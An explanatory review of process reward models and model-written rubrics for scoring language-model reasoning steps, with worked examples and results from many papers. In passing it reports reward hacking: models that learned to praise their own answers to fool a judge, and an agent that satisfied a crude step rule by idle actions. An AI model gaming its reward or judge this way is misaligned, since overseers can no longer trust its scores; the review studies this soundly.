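# Learned criteria for judging the reasoning steps of language models

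## Reasoning traces, rewards and rubrics

Large language models do better on hard problems when they write out their working before they answer. Developers train this ability mostly by rewarding right answers, which is easy when a computer can check them. They can also reward or check the working itself, but they need a standard for good working to do so. At first, people supplied this standard by marking individual steps right or wrong or by listing the qualities of good working. Newer methods learn it from examples of reasoning. Either a model learns to score steps, or one model writes criteria and another applies them.

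### One problem with one bad step

A jar holds 64 sweets, 16 of them red. A second jar holds 20 sweets, with the same share of red ones. How many red sweets does the second jar hold? Suppose a model writes this:

1. The share of red sweets in the first jar is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 on top against the 6 underneath, which leaves 1/4.
3. A quarter of 20 is 5, so the second jar holds 5 red sweets.

The answer is right, but the second step, which strikes out matching digits, is invalid. 16/64 equals 1/4 because 16 goes into 64 four times. The same step would turn 26/64 into 1/2, when its value is about 0.41.

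A **reasoning trace**, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each numbered line above is a **step**. Elsewhere a step may be a paragraph, or a single action by an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task). The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that simple rules such as splitting at line breaks can produce steps of very uneven size.

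An **outcome reward** depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so this trace gets the full reward. A **process reward model** scores each step. It might estimate the probabilities that the three steps are correct as 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution, which here gives about 0.09.

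A process reward model need not give any reason for its score, and the alternative is to write down what to look for. A **criterion** is one statement that a trace or step can satisfy or fail, such as "every simplification follows from a valid rule". A **rubric** is a set of criteria, usually with weights, though some papers call a single criterion "a rubric". A **generated criterion** is one that a model wrote. A **judge** is a model that decides whether a trace or step satisfies a criterion, and its decision is a **verdict**. According to Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, judges tend to prefer longer responses and their own output, and they have difficulty with problems they could not solve themselves. This last weakness makes it harder to check reasoning on problems at the limit of what models can do.

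*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates rubrics for the final response from rubrics for the intermediate steps. The distinction matters when reading the evidence because many of the best-known experiments judge whole answers rather than individual steps.

### Training on the answer alone

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the **policy**, attempts a problem many times, and each sampled attempt is a **rollout**. The training procedure scores the rollouts and makes the text of the better ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained this way on problems with checkable answers. Fixed rules set the reward by comparing the number in the answer box with the known answer, or by running the program against test cases. They also rewarded the model for putting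 its reasoning in the designated part of the response, but did not grade the reasoning itself. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The scoring method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. If rollout i earns the reward r_i, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its **advantage** is

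$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of four rollouts on the sweets problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. (The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one less than the group size gives advantages of ±0.87 instead.) If only one of the four were correct, its advantage would be about +1.73 and each wrong rollout would get about −0.58, so a correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are correct.

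If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no information about what to change. *APR* (2026) describes a widely used variant called DAPO, which discards these groups and samples new problems until the batch is full. Real groups are larger than four; DeepSeek-R1's training used 16 rollouts per question.

With an outcome reward, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If the digit-cancelling trace is one of the two correct rollouts, training therefore reinforces digit-cancelling along with the sound steps around it. Digit-cancelling should eventually become less likely, because it usually produces wrong answers on other problems, but nothing in this group discourages it.

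*DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step with a process reward model. The method normalised the scores across the group, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. This beat the outcome-only version in a small experiment on two benchmarks. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* rejected all learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including process-based ones, on the grounds that they invite **reward hacking**, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Its other reasons were that retraining such models takes a lot of computing and complicates the rest of training.

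### Step labels and lists of qualities

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI produced the standard early example of human step labels. They showed people solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, one step at a time, and asked them to label each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution. Any other step was negative. For most of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. The resulting training set, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

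Lightman and colleagues tested each reward model by sampling many solutions per problem and checking whether the one it scored highest had the right answer. They did not use the reward model to train the policy. The process reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly more than a reward model trained on final answers. On recent school and competition exams that were in neither model's training data, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the other 63.8%. The two training sets differed in size and in how the solutions had been chosen, so the team also compared smaller models trained on identical data, and step labels again gave better results. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two approaches on grade-school arithmetic, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to that study's smaller amount of step labelling.

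These scores are now out of date, since current models solve such problems easily. Many later papers still try to replace the method, which was also flawed as a gold standard. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at roughly 20%, despite trained annotators and a screening test.

A label of "negative" does not record what was wrong. Lists of qualities try to do that, and Lee and Hockenmaier sort the many lists in the literature into four categories:

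- **Groundedness**: the step is true to the information in the question. Had step 1 given the share as 18/64, it would fail.
- **Validity**: the step contains no error, given what came before. Step 2 fails.
- **Coherence**: the earlier steps supply what this step needs. Delete step 2, and the "quarter" in step 3 appears from nowhere, although a reader could still work it out.
- **Utility**: the step helps to reach the correct answer. Step 2, annoyingly, passes.

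So a step can be both invalid and useful. The survey reports that on olympiad-level problems, up to 51.8% of traces with correct answers were invalid. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores for grader models and found that those good at spotting invalid steps were usually good at spotting incoherent ones, but that skill at judging groundedness was a poor predictor of skill at judging validity. Process reward models trained on utility were markedly worse at finding errors than those trained on validity.

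Other lists use different criteria. *VersaPRM* (2025), for example, counts a step as good if it is correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful, and gives a middle grade to steps that are correct but add little. All such lists have trouble with the long traces of recent models, in which the model tries an idea and backtracks when it fails. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a mistake the model then corrects will score badly on both validity and utility, even if the idea was sensible to try.

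### From rubric to reward

A list of qualities can serve as a training signal once a judge can apply it thousands of times. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such lists to score whole answers, rather than reasoning steps, in medicine and science, where many questions have no single answer that a program could check.

For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric includes criteria for applying the dosage formula (weight 5), recommending about 150 milliequivalents (5), explaining why doctors correct the imbalance only partly at first (4), and writing out the multiplication (3). A response that writes out the multiplication will nearly always satisfy the formula criterion too. This overlap, in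 which verdicts on different criteria carry the same information, is called **redundancy**.

The simplest way to get a reward from the verdicts is a weighted average. If criterion j has weight w_j and its verdict c_j is 1 for satisfied and 0 for failed, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The same sum works for a reasoning trace. Suppose a rubric for the sweets problem asks that the trace set up the right fraction (weight 1), justify every simplification by a valid rule (weight 2) and apply the fraction to 20 (weight 1). The digit-cancelling trace satisfies the outer two and scores 2/4, or 0.5. Now add the rubric score to the outcome reward, and assume that the other correct rollout scores a full 1 on the rubric and the two wrong ones 0.5 each:

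| Rollout | Outcome reward | Advantage, outcome only | Rubric score | Total reward | Advantage, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, cancels digits | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.58 |
| Correct, sound | 1 | +1.00 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.35 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.96 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.96 |

Training now favours sound traces over those that reach the right answer by luck. But it still makes digit-cancelling somewhat more likely, because the rubric gave the whole trace a single score.

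Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark scored with physicians' rubrics. The model scored 23.9% when trained on a judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer. Training with model-written rubrics gave 35.9% if the model writing them saw the reference answer but only 32.0% if it didn't, so much of the benefit seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8%.

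The best results came from a version in which the judge read all the criteria and then gave a single overall rating, not from the weighted average. HealthBench is itself a rubric test, which suits a model trained on rubrics. The best relative gain over the plain rating was 31% on HealthBench, but 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

The experiment also included a fixed list of four generic statements, used for every question, that the response should be correct, complete, concise and helpful. This list did worse than rubrics written for the particular question. That is evidence against one short, very general list, but a careful list for a single subject might do better.

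### Why learn the criteria at all

Researchers give three reasons for replacing human labels and human lists with something learned. Each is a claim that experiments could support or undermine.

Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, describe the cost of annotation as a main obstacle to rewarding reasoning directly. Lightman and colleagues, for example, could not afford to repeat their large experiment under different conditions with human labellers, so they used their biggest reward model to label data for the smaller ones. But cost alone does not justify written criteria, because process reward models can also learn from automatic labels. As *LeanPRM* (2026) notes, these labels can come from how often sampled continuations of a step reach the right answer.

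**A fixed list of criteria stops distinguishing between traces as the policy changes.** Once every rollout satisfies a criterion, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Sheng and colleagues call this saturation. A fixed list can also miss behaviour that nobody foresaw. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites models that learned to praise their own responses, for example by announcing that the advice that followed was the most relevant, which often fooled the judge. A rubric written before training is unlikely to penalise that. The paper's evidence comes from whole answers and doesn't establish how quickly criteria for reasoning steps stop working.

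**People may not know which properties matter.** Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, argue that human intuition limits any list drawn up in advance. They had a model extract thousands of contrasts from reasoning traces, such as top-down versus bottom-up, and grouped them into six dimensions. Four annotators, who reviewed 25 responses each, found the analysis reasonable in 92–97% of cases, compared with 51% for an earlier list of four behaviours (verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal). This is odd support for a claim about the limits of human intuition, because it relies on human judgement of what looks reasonable. A property can look reasonable even if it is unrelated to whether the reasoning is sound.

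*DeepSeek-R1* goes further, hypothesizing that human-defined reasoning patterns may keep a model from finding better ones. If this is right, it is also a problem for generated criteria, because a model that has learned from human text may well write down the same preferences a person would have. A policy trained on those criteria would be no freer to explore.

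## Reward models that score steps without stated criteria

A developer who fears that written criteria will only repeat human preferences can leave them out and use the answer key instead, counting a step as good if it tends to lead to right answers. In principle, nobody then has to label individual steps or describe good reasoning. But several of these methods still use a description of good reasoning, either to produce the labels or to obtain the score.

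### Labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and much automatic labelling still uses its method. A model called the completer receives the problem and the trace up to the step being labelled, then writes N independent continuations. A program checks their final answers. The step's **soft label** is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Its **hard label** is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Both are called Monte Carlo labels because they depend on random sampling. A reward model then learns to predict the labels from the text, so it can score new traces without generating continuations.

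Suppose N is 8 and three continuations reach the right answer. Then

$$\hat p = \frac{3}{8} = 0.375, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.375 \times 0.625}{8}} \approx 0.17$$

If 3 of 8 continuations succeed from one step and 5 of 8 succeed from the next, the apparent improvement of 0.25 is about as large as its standard error (0.24), so it may be due to chance. Halving the standard error requires four times as many continuations.

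Hard labels have a different problem, which is that a bad step is marked good if even one continuation reaches the right answer. More sampling makes this error more likely. If the completer happens to reach the right answer from a bad step 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 continuations and 96% with 64. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations, and accuracy fell as the number of continuations grew, which they attributed to false positives.

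The labels were still good enough to train on. Rewarding each step raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, while a reward model that scored whole solutions raised it to 81.8%.

Labeling steps by sampling continuations takes a lot of computation. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 extra attempts, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, put the total computation at 38.8 times that of training a reward model on final answers. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a shortcut from an earlier system, OmegaPRM, which finds the first wrong step by binary search, so ten steps need about four checks. The search relies on continuations failing after a wrong step, but they often reach the correct answer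 anyway.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Continuations measure how likely a trace is to reach the right answer, so an incorrect step can still get a high label. In the sweets problem, cancelling the sixes is invalid but gives the right fraction, so any competent continuation will reach the answer 5 and the step gets a label of 1.

A step with a wrong result can also score well if later steps correct it. Suppose step 2 had claimed that 16/64 equals 1/3. A third of 20 is not a whole number of sweets, so the completer may go back and redo the fraction. If it does so in five of eight attempts, the soft label is 0.625 and the hard label is 1. Conversely, a correct first step on an olympiad problem gets 0 if the completer is too weak to finish the solution.

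*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares reward models trained on three sets of labels: labels derived from eight continuations per step, labels that a language model gave the same solutions, and PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled set. One test was ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step of a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones. In the other test, the reward model picked the best of eight solutions, and the answer of that solution was checked.

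| Source of step labels | Training samples | F1, grade-school problems | F1, olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | F1, average of four sets | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the methods in opposite orders. Reward models trained on continuation labels are slightly better at picking solutions with correct answers, although a simple majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three methods. Reward models trained on human labels are much better at finding errors. The first test does not penalise a reward model for giving high scores to solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

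ProcessBench contains 521 solutions like the digit-cancelling trace, with a right answer and a wrong step. A Qwen model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on human labels in 38.2%. (These are averages over four problem sets, one of which has only seven such cases.)

To fix this, the team kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the model judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% remained, and training on them worked about as well as training on the judge's labels for the full set. A final 7-billion-parameter model, built with the same filter, found 53.9% of the errors in solutions that reached right answers. So the improvement came from supplementing outcomes with a judge that reads the step.

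On filtered data, hard labels clearly beat soft ones. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead uses the raw shares as soft labels, so that uncertain estimates near 0.5 have less influence. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues object that a correct step on a hard problem then gets a label well below 1, which makes correct steps harder to distinguish from incorrect ones.

### Step scores from an outcome model

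Yuan and colleagues found a way to get step scores without labelling any steps. They train an ordinary outcome reward model, which learns only whether whole solutions are correct, but they build its score from two language models: a reference model π_ref, which stays fixed, and a model π_φ that starts as a copy and then trains. The reward for a solution **y** is

$$r_\phi(\mathbf{y}) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi_\phi(\mathbf{y}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{y})\bigr]$$

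where β is a constant. Training adjusts π_φ until high rewards go with correct solutions. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so both logarithms split into sums, and each token has its own **implicit process reward**:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is token t and **y**_{<t} is the text before it. Suppose the reference model gives the word "Cancel" a probability of 0.4 after step 1 of the sweets trace, and the trained model gives it 0.1. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05, so the word's score is 0.05 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about −0.07. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

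These running totals have a precise meaning. Dividing the reward by β and taking the exponential gives the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is the ratio for the text so far times the ratio for the rest. Averaged over continuations that the reference model might write, the second factor is exactly 1, because the probabilities of π_φ add up to 1. Therefore

$$\sum_{i \le t} r_\phi(y_i) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\phi(\mathbf{y})/\beta} \mid \mathbf{y}_{\le t}\right]$$

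The step scores up to step t add up to a kind of average of the final reward over all continuations, computed without sampling any of them. This total lies between the plain average, which corresponds to a soft label, and the maximum, which corresponds to a hard one. But the equation holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it guarantees only that the step scores agree with the model's own outcome reward. If that reward is wrong, the step scores are wrong too.

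In tests on competition problems, the method picked better solutions than Yuan and colleagues' own version of *Math-Shepherd* and used a small fraction of the compute. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to the training did not improve the results further.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used these scores to train a policy. Their method, PRIME, samples rollouts, checks the answers, uses the results to update the reward model, and then combines the token rewards with the outcome reward. Updating the reward model alongside the policy makes it harder for the policy to exploit a fixed set of mistakes in the reward model. These updates are practical because they need only the outcome labels that training already produces. Compared with outcome rewards alone, PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples and improved performance on hard mathematics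 problems by 6.9%.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used ProcessBench to test how well two reward models of this type from Cui's group locate mistakes. Both averaged about 31, far below the 56.5 for a model trained on human labels. On competition problems, they recognised fewer than 40% of the error-free solutions as error-free. A likely cause, according to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), is that training fits only the total for a complete solution, whereas the method scores partial ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) adds that token-level scores tend to be noisy and often generalise poorly. A reward can evidently help a policy get more answers right even if it locates mistakes poorly.

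*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses no separate reward model. It scores an agent's actions by the log-ratio of the probabilities that two models give them: a model trained with reinforcement learning and its base model. If the environment responds at random, the equation has extra terms that do not cancel, so the score is only approximate.

### Writing an analysis before scoring

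A **generative process reward model** writes a short analysis of a step and then scores it. In the version that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe as common, the score comes from the model's preference between the words "yes" and "no" once the analysis is finished:

$$r_t = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}}$$

The q values are the raw scores that the model assigns to "yes" and "no". For the digit-cancelling step, the analysis might include a fraction for which the same move fails. If q is then 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no", the step scores 0.12. Training can use example analyses as well as step labels. Some systems, such as GenPRM, also write code to check a calculation, and others sample several analyses and vote.

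Some indirect evidence suggests that writing out reasoning before judging helps. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues prompted general models to act as judges on ProcessBench, o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.9, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 71.5 and beat a conventional Qwen model more than twice its size, which scored 61.2. The comparison is loose because the models also differ in other ways.

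A reader can check an analysis, but it concerns one step of one trace, and another model may judge the same step differently. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model for systems that search documents before answering, using step labels from a reasoning model that follows a written rubric. In an audit, a stronger model relabelled 500 samples with the same rubric. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The last figure is rough because only a tenth of the samples were reasoning steps. *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement to the subjectivity of deciding whether a thought adds useful information, which is a fair explanation but also a reason to doubt a reward built on such labels.

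### Comparing traces as graphs

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) observes that most process reward models classify steps without modelling how the steps depend on one another. This is a serious limitation in long traces, where a model may start an approach, abandon it and return to it twenty steps later. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turn each trace into a graph to show these dependencies.

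The method first splits the trace at blank lines and adjusts the boundaries using words that often open a new step. A language model then goes through the steps in order and chooses which earlier step or steps each one follows from. A step with two successors is a branch, and a step with two predecessors merges two lines of thought. Each run of steps with no branch or merge is collapsed into a single node.

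The next stage compares two traces for the same problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as judge, sees each trace in two forms: a summary of every node with its place in the graph, and the full text of the main path from the first step to the answer. It decides which trace is better on each of four qualities, and then which is better overall. The authors chose all four by hand:

- **Efficient structure**: the trace avoids needless branches, restarts and rechecks.
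- **Effective structure**: it stays on the problem and makes no illogical jumps.
- **Efficient steps**: individual steps avoid repetition and padding.
- **Effective steps**: individual steps are valid and consistent.

So the design does have stated criteria at the labelling stage, but the judge weighs them case by case, without fixed weights. The judge compared only traces with correct answers, so that the labels would reflect the quality of the reasoning and not repeat the outcome reward. To limit the effect of presentation order, the judge saw each pair in both orders, and only consistent preferences counted.

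The result was 103,000 labelled pairs, on which the authors trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model. If it gives two traces scores s_a and s_b, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

The model gives one score to a whole trace and does not score individual steps. A difference of 1 between two scores means a probability of 73%. The labels come from the graph.

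The reward model agreed with the judge's labels on 88.6% of about 1,500 held-out pairs, which shows that it can reproduce those labels but not that they were correct. Accuracy on outside benchmarks is better evidence. When Zhang, Li and colleagues sampled 16 traces per problem from Qwen3-8B and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 44.7% to 64.0%, although the reward model's training data included no traces with wrong answers.

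For reinforcement learning they combined its score s with the outcome reward r_v, which is 1 or 0:

$$r = r_v\left(0.8 + \frac{0.2}{1 + e^{-s}}\right)$$

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however good the reasoning, and a right one gets between 0.8 and 1. Suppose the digit-cancelling trace has a score of −1 and the sound trace +1. Their rewards are 0.85 and 0.95. In a group with two wrong rollouts, their advantages are +0.90 and +1.10, so training still strongly encourages digit-cancelling. The reward model matters more when all four rollouts are correct, because outcome rewards then give no signal, while dividing by the standard deviation turns small differences in reasoning into full-sized advantages.

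Across three policies, average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks were 2 to 4 points higher with the combined reward than with the outcome reward alone, and computing time was about a tenth longer. The paper also states a theorem that the combined reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This seems too strong, because two policies that always answer correctly are equally good under the outcome reward, but the one with higher-scoring traces gets a higher combined reward.

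### Asking one question about each step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, train no reward model at all. They use a commercial "decision model", Jev 1.13, which answers yes/no questions with a probability. For every step of an agent's attempt at a task, their method, DM-PRM, asks whether the step made progress. If p is the answer for one step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group of rollouts, the step's advantage is

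$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{rollout}} + w\,\frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

where w is a weight. One test environment was ALFWorld, a text version of household chores such as putting a hot cup in a cabinet. At the start of training the average step scored 0.15, picking something up 0.37 and an action with no effect 0.06. If σ were 0.2, those two kinds of step would receive +1.1 and −0.45. This credit exists even when every rollout fails, as happened in 9 of the first 16 groups.

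After 150 rounds of training with Fan and colleagues' method, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 90.0% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 66.3% when trained with outcome rewards alone. In unfamiliar rooms, the method raised success from 63.7% to 92.9%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. The gains were smaller, 2 to 7 points, when Fan and colleagues added the method to algorithms that already credit individual steps. Scoring cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run.

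In WebShop, an untrained agent mostly buys the wrong thing, so buying scored 0.08 on average, compared with 0.47 for going back to the search page. Training on the raw scores taught the agent to browse rather than buy. Fan and colleagues therefore compared each action only with others of the same type, such as one purchase with another.

The method needs no step labels for training, but it does use written criteria. The ALFWorld question also lists the actions that deserve a "yes" (going somewhere new that might hold a needed object, picking that object up, using the right appliance) and those that deserve a "no" (repeating a step, handling something irrelevant). The WebShop question is longer, and Fan and colleagues chose its wording by testing four versions on scripted episodes whose good and bad steps they knew in advance. The decision model also receives information about how the episode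 ended.

One experiment replaced the decision model with a simple rule that credited any valid action that had an effect and was not a repeat. The policy learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but achieved nothing. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in 11.4% of familiar-room tasks, against 37.1% with outcome rewards alone and 72.1% with the decision model, with only one run of each. The experiment shows that a crude rule is easy to exploit, but it did not test a model working without written criteria. The decision model applied a longer written list, and the ablation changed the wording of that list without ever removing it.

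The decision model's input was a log of actions and the environment's responses, without the reasoning that the policy wrote before acting. It is not known whether one general question would work as well on the paragraphs of a mathematical argument.

### Scores that nobody can take apart

Learned scores are attractive because they can respond to anything in the text that predicts success, including patterns that no researcher has named, but some of those patterns may have nothing to do with sound reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that four published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses, which suggests that the models had largely gone back to grading the answer. This was not apparent from the scores themselves, so the team had to suspect the problem and count where the lowest scores fell.

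With a written criterion, a researcher can examine its verdicts separately, compare them with human judgements, or remove it from the reward and see what changes. A single score can be tested only indirectly, such as by editing a trace and seeing whether the score changes, and these tests work only for properties that someone has already thought of. The graph-based reward model's labels began as four separate judgements, but its output merges them. If it gives the digit-cancelling trace a low score, a researcher can't tell from the score whether the cause was the invalid step or only the clumsy wording.

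## Deriving criteria from reasoning traces

Written criteria are easier to inspect than a single learned score, but someone has to write them. Several methods have a language model write them from reasoning traces, so that the criteria reflect what models do when they reason. The criteria it can find depend largely on whether it compares several correct solutions to one problem, correct solutions with wrong ones, or thousands of traces from different problems.

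### Steps that correct traces share

If several correct solutions to a problem share a step, that step may well be necessary. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to derive criteria for problems that combine a picture with a question. The method is also known as AutoRubric-R1V and is different from the evaluation framework called Autorubric. In one problem, the model has to find how many small rhombuses make up a telescopic door that is 8 wide when open. Each rhombus has sides of 0.4 and an angle of 60°. In one trace, the model reasons that the angle makes each rhombus as wide as its side, and divides 8 by 0.4 to get 20. In another, it gets 10, changes this to 11, and then states that the correct number is 20, which earns the same full outcome reward as the first trace.

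The policy, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, first trained on outcome rewards for one pass through the data so that it would solve more of the problems. It then generated eight traces for each problem. If more than three reached the right answer, a text-only model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the correct traces and listed the steps they shared. For the door problem, a criterion might be that the trace establishes the width of each rhombus as 0.4. During training, a judge checks the criteria against the text of a trace, without seeing the picture. The rubric score is the share of criteria satisfied, and it applies to the whole trace even though each criterion describes a step.

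Of 38,870 training problems, 26,144 (67%) received a rubric, with an average of 3.47 criteria per rubric. Two graduate students rated 100 rubrics for relevance and correctness, giving a mean of 4.18 out of 5. Jia and colleagues call the agreement between the two raters strong, but their ratings differed by 0.82 on average, which is a lot when the mean is so close to the top of the scale.

The table gives average results on five benchmarks. The last column leaves out right answers that contradict the conclusion of the model's own reasoning.

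| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Right answers | Right answers consistent with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 45.2% |
| Outcome reward | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Outcome reward and a judge without criteria | 53.1% | 49.4% |
| Outcome reward and derived criteria | 55.3% | 53.2% |

Training on answers alone widened the gap between the two columns from 3.8 to 6.7 points, and the criteria narrowed it to 2.0. Consistency is a weak test, though, since the digit-cancelling trace would pass because its answer follows from its faulty working.

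Agreement among traces can also turn one way of solving a problem into a requirement. The eight traces come from the same policy, so a step may be common only because the policy usually uses one method. Suppose most correct traces for the sweets problem reduce 16/64 to 1/4, and the rubric therefore requires it. A trace that multiplies 20 by 16 and divides the result by 64 is equally correct, but fails that criterion. In a group with three correct rollouts that satisfy the whole rubric, its advantage is −1.73, the same as a wrong answer among three right ones would get from an outcome reward. Giving the rubric less weight would not help, because all four answers are correct, so only the rubric makes their rewards differ, and the advantage calculation rescales that difference.

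A shared step can also be wrong. If most of the correct traces cancelled the sixes, they would have that mistake in common. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues prompt gpt-oss-120b to check every calculation and leave out wrong ones, even if several traces contain them. The criteria therefore depend on that model's judgement as well as on agreement among the traces. gpt-oss-120b is far larger than the policy, although Jia and colleagues present their method as needing no stronger teacher.

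Problems that the policy cannot solve get no rubric, and the threshold of four correct traces excludes many others. A problem has a 64% chance of reaching the threshold if the policy solves it half the time, and an 11% chance if the policy solves it a quarter of the time. The hardest problems, where guidance on the reasoning would be most useful, therefore tend to have only the outcome reward. Rubrics for 20% of the problems still clearly improved results over having none, and higher coverage improved them further.

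### Contrasts between right and wrong traces

Correct traces do not reveal which mistakes to look for. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, use incorrect traces as well. Their method, SRaR, starts by building a rubric for each problem in three stages. First, GPT-5 writes several solutions. Second, the pipeline sorts them by whether their answers match the known one. Third, GPT-5 receives both labelled groups and the correct answer, and writes a rubric that captures what separates the groups.

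The resulting dataset covers 16,560 mathematics problems, with 7.5 items per problem on average. One item always checks the final answer, and the rest are of three types:

- **SUGGEST**: a key step on the standard route to the solution (4.6 per problem).
- **PITFALL**: a mistake to avoid (1.3 per problem).
- **BONUS**: an optional piece of clever or efficient reasoning (0.7 per problem).

In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the two equations gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, so the answer is 10. The three SUGGEST items are multiplying the equations, expanding the product and isolating the result. The PITFALL is expanding the product wrongly, especially by dropping the 2. The BONUS is for getting the answer without solving for x or y.

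The PITFALL is the most useful of these, because it names a specific and tempting error. The BONUS adds little, since a trace that satisfies the SUGGEST items will almost always earn it too. Another valid solution satisfies none of the SUGGEST items. Solving the equations in the ordinary way shows that xy is either 5 + 2√6 or 5 − 2√6. These are reciprocals, so xy + 1/(xy) is 10 in both cases. Adding wrong traces to the comparison therefore does not stop a rubric from favouring one path. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may reflect GPT-5's preferred patterns of reasoning, particularly where the sampled solutions include few alternatives.

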